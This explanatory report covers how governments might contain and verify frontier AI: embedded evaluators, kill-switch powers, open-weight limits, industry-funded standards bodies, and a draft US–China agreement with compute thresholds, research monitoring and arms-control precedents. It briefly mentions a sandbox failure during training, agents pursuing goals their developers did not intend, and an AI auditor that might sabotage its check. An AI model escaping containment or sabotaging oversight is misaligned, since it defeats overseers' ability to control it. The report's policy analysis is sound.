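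Under Executive Order 14409, officials get evidence from tests of what a model can do, but not evidence of how it is contained. Government evaluators with 30 days' access to a new model might find that it can hack at an expert level, but they would not learn whether its weights are on a server with an open connection. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because a model that is better at hacking needs a stronger sandbox.

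Employees can often say where the weak points are. An engineer may know that a colleague opened the firewall for an experiment last month, which no published framework would mention. Whistleblower protection helps with serious wrongdoing, but few people will risk their job over one careless exception. Routine private interviews would probably reveal more of these exceptions.

Some protections can be confirmed only at the site. An inspector has to trace the cables to know that a network is air-gapped and examine the hardware to know that an egress limit works. Of the instruments in the table, only the proposed Kill Switch Act mentions such a visit, and only after an incident and an order, when the weights might already be somewhere else.

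#### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered to go further than the law requires. In June Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to test them. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

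An independent evaluator embedded in a company could watch the company make safety decisions. When OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert, such an evaluator could at least have objected, and would have known about the alert weeks before the public did.

OpenAI has begun to keep its promise through its November pilot programme with METR and three other groups. Because OpenAI can still withhold material, the evaluators have much less access than an inspector who could examine anything. They also have no power to stop a run, and a company that invites evaluators can later ask them to leave.

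Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder because as models become more powerful, it is less clear why they act as they do. This is an argument for admitting evaluators early, while they can still follow much of what happens.

### Why an order reaches a hosted model but not a downloaded copy

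When people use a hosted model, their prompts go to servers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can reject the prompts, cancel customers' access keys or stop running the model. Anthropic also sold its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and the June shutdown covered those services. Outsiders could send a prompt to check that the model was unavailable, but they would have needed internal records or a visit to tell whether Anthropic was still running it for itself.

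A downloaded copy of a model runs on someone else's chips and needs nothing from the developer. A government can order the developer to take the file down and order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting the model. It would have to order each company separately, and the orders would not reach copies on private machines or in other countries.

The law has barely begun to deal with models whose weights can be copied. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights. The department could change the definitions each year and would have to consider how companies release their weights, but a new definition would not add a kill switch to a file that lacks one. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall an open-weight model, which would stop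 official downloads in the EU but would not affect existing copies.

For open-weight models, a regulator therefore has to act before publication or fall back on controls over chips and cloud services.

### Objections to stronger powers

Many of the objections concern who would have the power to order a shutdown. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether the US government can now shut down an American laboratory whenever somebody finds a flaw, even though all software has flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June order as a licensing regime that nobody had asked for. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, and reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. Whatever the motive was, an official who wanted to punish a critic could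 use the same kind of letter.

Rozenshtein and Lieu conclude from this that Congress should write proper rules. A statute can set thresholds, require evidence and let a court review the decision. The Kill Switch Act does some of this, but one of its triggers, loss of control, is very broad. It covers any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. AI agents do this in small ways all the time, so a hostile secretary would rarely lack a pretext to act. Amodei has called for a federal power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism.

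#### A standards body that the industry pays for

The opposite worry is regulatory capture, where companies end up controlling their regulator. About a month after the Fable shutdown, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the body, which would test frontier models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but later a model might have to pass before it could be sold in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the idea, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

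Hassabis responds to the concern that companies would capture the body by giving independent experts most of the seats on its board. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, is not satisfied. He argues that international banking standards worked because countries that ignored them faced consequences, while a process limited to the companies mainly solves the companies' problems. Hassabis also wants the tests to cover foreign and open-weight models, but has not explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part. The body would test models before release, so it would have had no obvious role in a sandbox failure during training.

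A government agency with its own budget would be harder for AI companies to capture than a regulator funded by the industry, but it would still need experts, most of whom work for those companies or hope to. Industry funding would at least let a regulator pay competitive salaries. Whatever form the regulator takes, publishing its tests and the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice favouritism.

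#### Cost and the risk from inspectors

Stopping a model harms people who depend on it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a weakness that, according to the company, gave attackers nothing new. The harm would be greater if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider this risk and would allow milder steps, such as disabling one ability or moving users to an older version. Smaller companies would find compliance expensive, which is why most of these laws exempt them.

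Inspections create security risks. Each inspector who enters a weight enclave is another person a foreign agency could bribe, and a government that collects security plans from every leading company becomes an attractive target. Executive Order 14409 requires protection against leaks and disloyal insiders, and the Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' submissions from freedom of information requests. An agency can reduce the risk further by testing models on the developer's machines without copying the weights. Inspectors can check an egress limit at the system's boundary without access to the weights.

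Wiblin uses the security objection to argue for inspection. He thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it better access to the models than the US government has. He offers no evidence of theft. But a company that keeps inspectors out on security grounds should be able to show that its security is good, and it can hardly do that without letting someone look.

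### Regulating companies or models

Most of these laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the test should mainly be of the company. A developer would be covered if, for example, it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. The paper bases this approach on the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change faster than the rules. Ball joined the Trump administration's science office after co-writing the paper.

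Critics object to compute thresholds because the cost of computing falls and a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models. California's unsuccessful SB 1047 drew this criticism in 2024, and its sponsors added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. A product may also combine several models with other software, so no single model accounts for what the product can do. Some dangers, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee, do not come from the model itself.

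The events of 2026 support this argument, at least for containment. Shared credentials, a badly restricted software server and an ignored alert were faults in how a company worked, and they would have weakened the containment of any model it was testing. A regulator with authority over the company could inspect its sandboxes before any particular model existed, without having to decide whether an unreleased research model had crossed a threshold.

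But a spending test does not cover anyone who gets a powerful model cheaply. A small firm could download open weights and remove the safeguards, or a criminal group could buy a stolen copy, without spending enough to come under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a place. The developer is the right target for rules meant to keep the first copy from leaving, because it holds the weights and decides who can access them.

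## Draft international agreements and their arms-control precedents

Neither American nor Chinese law can stop a company in the other country from training a dangerous model, so several groups have drafted agreements between states. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a fourth colleague. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they think companies are likely to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make one safe. They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

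The proposal calls for the United States and China to lead the agreement and for nearly every other country to join. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

### Limits on training and hardware

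The draft would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because many of their weights are public and nobody can take them back.

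Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them where necessary, though the owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

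Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent of theoretical speed and less precise arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could pass the reporting limit of 10²² FLOP within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

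The limit on further training is easier to break. An unregistered cluster could do 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate, or ten weeks at the faster one. The memory limit helps, because the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would not fit on 16 H100s, but someone could still retrain a smaller model.

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in California's law. A training run of that size costs about $1.4 million at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each H100. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The drafters set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods will make models of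 a given size more capable.

### How other proposals set their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared these limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts their limits on computing speed into equivalent numbers of H100s.

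| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

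The thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, with the cost of a single run at the threshold ranging from about $1.4 million to $1.4 billion. Miotti and Aguirre set the same training limit, but Miotti also limits speed, which makes his proposal much stricter. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while 100,000 would need less than ten months.

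A high threshold is easier to check because a violator needs a large site, which outsiders have some chance of finding, but a low one leaves a wider margin for error about which models are dangerous. In 1963 the nuclear powers faced a similar choice and left underground explosions out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty because they were hard to detect. The MIRI draft does the opposite by setting its limit at 16 H100s, although Scher and colleagues say that clusters may become quite difficult to find below 100.

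The other proposals have the same problem. Miotti's would require a license for 100 or more H100s, few enough to fit in a shipping container. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre's and Al Ramiah's proposals include none of the listed methods for finding hidden hardware.

### Checking limits on research

Limits on training would weaken every year if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computation. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. The draft would therefore restrict research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain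 legal.

Such research would be harder for inspectors to detect than a training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations with the relevant skills, five for checking registered chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 only make violations less likely, for instance by having leaders publicly forbid them, so they aren't verification in the usual sense.

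The main difficulty is that research needs little hardware. Scher cites a study in which Barnett traced the innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. The draft would let anyone own twice that many chips without registering them, and 16 H100s could perform 10²¹ FLOP in two days. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

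One of the mechanisms takes advantage of this need:

1. A secret group develops a better training method on a few unregistered chips.
2. To build a powerful model with it, the group needs a large cluster, and most large clusters are in registered data centres.
3. Before the run, the group has to submit its code, and reviewers or an automated program compare the methods in it with those already known.
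4. An unfamiliar method suggests that somebody has done forbidden research.

This would catch a company that had to use a registered site, but not a state with thousands of hidden chips, which could test its methods and train the final model without submitting anything.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families, since exposing a military programme might put them in danger.

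Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. An AI could read all their code and experiment records and report only whether it had found forbidden research, so that inspectors didn't learn the companies' secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the companies had submitted everything. They would also have to trust the AI, even though someone might trick it or it might sabotage the check.

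Tracking people is feasible while few have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview many of them regularly. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as they did for Soviet weapons scientists through a centre founded in 1994. These measures would help little once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few people who might reveal it.

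A ban could slow research even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier level. If 10 per cent remained and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency that had been tripling every year would grow by about 12 per cent a year, and a tenfold gain would take about 21 years instead of two. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are rough, and AI systems that do research could make up for the missing people.

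In the United States, a research ban would also raise the free-speech questions from the *Bernstein* case. Federal law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials used this rule to try to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but they dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

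### What earlier treaties show

The IAEA's work is the closest model for monitoring registered data centres. The agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may use nuclear power if they accept inspections. The MIRI draft would similarly let countries keep their AI chips if they allow others to monitor the chips.

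The IAEA has had more trouble with undeclared sites, and relied on intelligence from member states to uncover secret work in Iran and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. Many people still consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but the MIRI drafters would regard even one superintelligence as a failure.

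START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and the two sides exchanged site locations and data from missile tests. The earlier INF treaty on medium-range missiles allowed inspections outside former missile factories for up to 13 years. Inspectors there weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

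Inspectors at the gate of a data centre would have a harder job than arms-control inspectors. They could notice a lorry full of chips but not a disk of model weights in somebody's bag, and the weights might be sent over a network instead. Long negotiations would also be a problem. START took nine years to negotiate, with interruptions. If training efficiency tripled every year for that long, a training run that needed 10,000 chips when the talks began would need only one when they ended.

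Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory that the other member can't refuse. This right is unusually strong, but according to Scher, nobody has ever used it. It may have deterred some violations, but no member requested an inspection even after international investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Requesting an inspection means accusing another member, which can damage relations, reveal intelligence sources and embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing.

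The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year to each country. But these would be harder to obtain than under the chemical convention, whose executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. In the draft, every member of the council has to approve an inspection, and the council would start with just the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and similar methods. If these services found a suspicious building in the other country, the agreement would not guarantee access to it.

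The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no body to verify compliance. Members hold a review conference every five years and exchange information, but the exchanges aren't legally binding. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the proposed text, arguing that inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose companies' secrets.

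AI companies and governments could make both arguments against inspecting data centres. Biology also resembles AI in that laboratories can be small, permitted research can look like forbidden research, and the dangerous product can multiply. The convention shows that states may agree to a ban they can't verify, and that a major power may then ignore it.

### How AI differs from uranium and warheads

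Inspectors can weigh a country's declared uranium and plutonium, and if none is missing, nobody has made a bomb from it. The same check doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched. Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, since they can be counted and are very hard to make. But they are also ordinary commercial goods, which companies buy by the million and can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one in minutes.

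The number of chips needed for a violation also changes, so a limit on chips has to keep falling as training methods improve. The IAEA can design its checks around a few kilograms of plutonium, a quantity that stays much the same for decades because physics determines roughly how much a bomb requires.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors can swab a building's surfaces and find particles of enriched uranium long after the enrichment equipment is gone. But erasing a chip removes any record of the model it trained, so inspectors would need a record that a monitoring device made during training.

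Arms-control treaties can also tolerate a little cheating. When each side had 6,000 warheads, a country would have gained little by hiding 50 more, so inspectors only had to detect violations large enough to matter. Under an agreement to prevent superintelligence, inspectors would have to detect the first serious violation. The drafters want stronger checks than those in most earlier treaties, even though AI is in several ways harder to check.

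### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett argues that governments should act before they are sure that AI is dangerous, because some developments would permanently reduce their ability to restrain it. He lists 15 such developments, and considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

The irreversible developments are better training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less training, and the creation, release or independent survival of a catastrophically dangerous model. Researchers can't unlearn a method, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Developments that are difficult to reverse include the spread of chips and society's growing dependence on AI. Three of the four reversible developments are political: AI companies' influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and their unwillingness to punish violations.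 The fourth is the discovery of ways to defeat chip monitoring, which engineers might be able to fix.

If these grades are right, waiting for political agreement is risky even if agreement eventually comes. Leaders might change their minds after an accident, but by then the chips could be spread across thousands of small data centres and the methods published. Barnett adds that no one knows where the points of no return are, so governments may notice one only after passing it.

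The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the argument leaves out the permanent harm that restraint itself might cause. Governments seldom give up surveillance powers once they have them. Deaths from diseases that better AI would have helped to cure are also irreversible. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for measures that impose little burden and that a government could later drop, and much weaker for a halt lasting decades.

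### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything stronger. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The member taking action would have to give its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

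Governments have used most of these measures against nuclear programmes. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea, though they did not stop North Korea's programme. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

In all these cases, the target was much weaker than the states acting against it. An AI agreement would be hardest to enforce if the United States or China violated it. Each has a veto in the Security Council and would have another in the agreement's own council, so neither body could act against them. Enforcement would depend on what each country was prepared to do alone against the other.

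An attack on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers, and it could be based on a mistake, since a suspicious power reading may have an innocent cause. A government whose territory had just been bombed might well break its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that an open threat deters better than a vague one, and that written conditions make force harder to misuse. Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is plausible for action against a small country, but attacking a nuclear power would itself risk a catastrophe.

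Enforcement might also come too late. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent use could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, which is less time than the accused country has to explain itself. The limit is deliberately low, so a run just above it may not be dangerous, and other countries may have more than three days to respond. But once a dangerous model has been trained, bombing the data centre would not destroy any copies stored elsewhere.

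Scher and colleagues accept that allowing chips to exist leaves less time to respond to a violation. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the use of today's AI. They mention two alternatives. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or they could put important data centres in other countries, which could seize the centres if a member left the agreement.

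A member leaving the agreement would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters found no earlier treaty with such demanding exit terms. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse, and the other members would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

### The case against such agreements

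A long halt would deprive people of any benefits that better AI systems would have brought. Existing models would remain available, and the draft allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. But some benefits might come only from more capable general systems, and nobody can say how large those would be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, expect costs to industry and financial markets, and accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

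They think the danger justifies these drawbacks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and most respondents gave a lower probability. Someone who puts the risk far below 10 per cent, or expects researchers to solve the safety problems in time, could reasonably reject the agreement.

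Checking research would involve close surveillance. The proposals include tracking where researchers work, interviewing them, reading their code, monitoring their computers and putting auditors in their offices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A confidential line for whistleblowers carries less risk because it intrudes on almost nobody, but software that records everything a researcher types could be used against a critic as easily as against a secret AI project.

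The agreement would also concentrate power in the governments of the United States and China, which would appoint the head of the technical body and could veto its decisions. They could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, which would have to obey the new rules. They could invite other states onto the council but would not have to. Countries without large AI industries would give up a future technology under rules they could not change.

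Scher and colleagues answer that the present course could concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it. This is a serious reply for anyone who expects such a system soon. It is less convincing if AI keeps improving gradually and several companies and countries have similar systems, because the agreement would then concentrate power that might otherwise have stayed dispersed.

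Cheating would also become more rewarding when others complied, because a secret project could overtake rivals that had stopped, perhaps with far fewer chips than an open race would require. The drafters regard this advantage as an illusion because a superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. A government that believes this has little reason to cheat, but one that thinks it could control a superintelligence has a strong reason. Inspections can reduce the temptation, but the agreement would be much more stable if both powers feared losing control of a superintelligence.

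### Slowing development and preparing to verify

A government that doesn't want a halt may still want to slow AI development or require certain safety methods. Barnett points out that this would take largely the same equipment and inspectors as a halt, because the government would still have to know what the chips were doing. Checking would be easier if the rule covered only the largest training runs, since those take place at sites that outsiders can often find. Such a rule would do little about dangerous models that someone could train on a smaller cluster, which is why MIRI's draft agreement proposes lower limits.

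Governments could begin preparing for a halt without limiting training. Barnett wants them to locate existing chips, put tamper-resistant location checks in new ones, and require companies to report their models' abilities. He also suggests that small buyers rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. These steps would cost far less than a halt, although universities and small companies would lose some independence.

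The inspection technology also needs work. Relying on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues expect chip controls that could withstand a capable state acting in secret to take two to five years to develop. The Oxford report gives a similar estimate for data centres. Training a given model would need fewer chips by then, so if governments postponed research on verification until they wanted an agreement, the equipment might arrive too late for the threshold they had in mind.

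Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China might build up to an agreement in stages. In 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check this. Next, they could promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. After that they might set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres each year, and announce large training runs in advance. They would test inspections together and negotiate limits only after these steps.

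An advantage of this order over signing a complete treaty at once is that each government could check the other's lists against its own intelligence before giving anything up. The two countries could also try out inspections at a few commercial data centres, where a failure would do little harm. The trials would provide less evidence about inspecting military sites, and companies could keep training larger models in the meantime.
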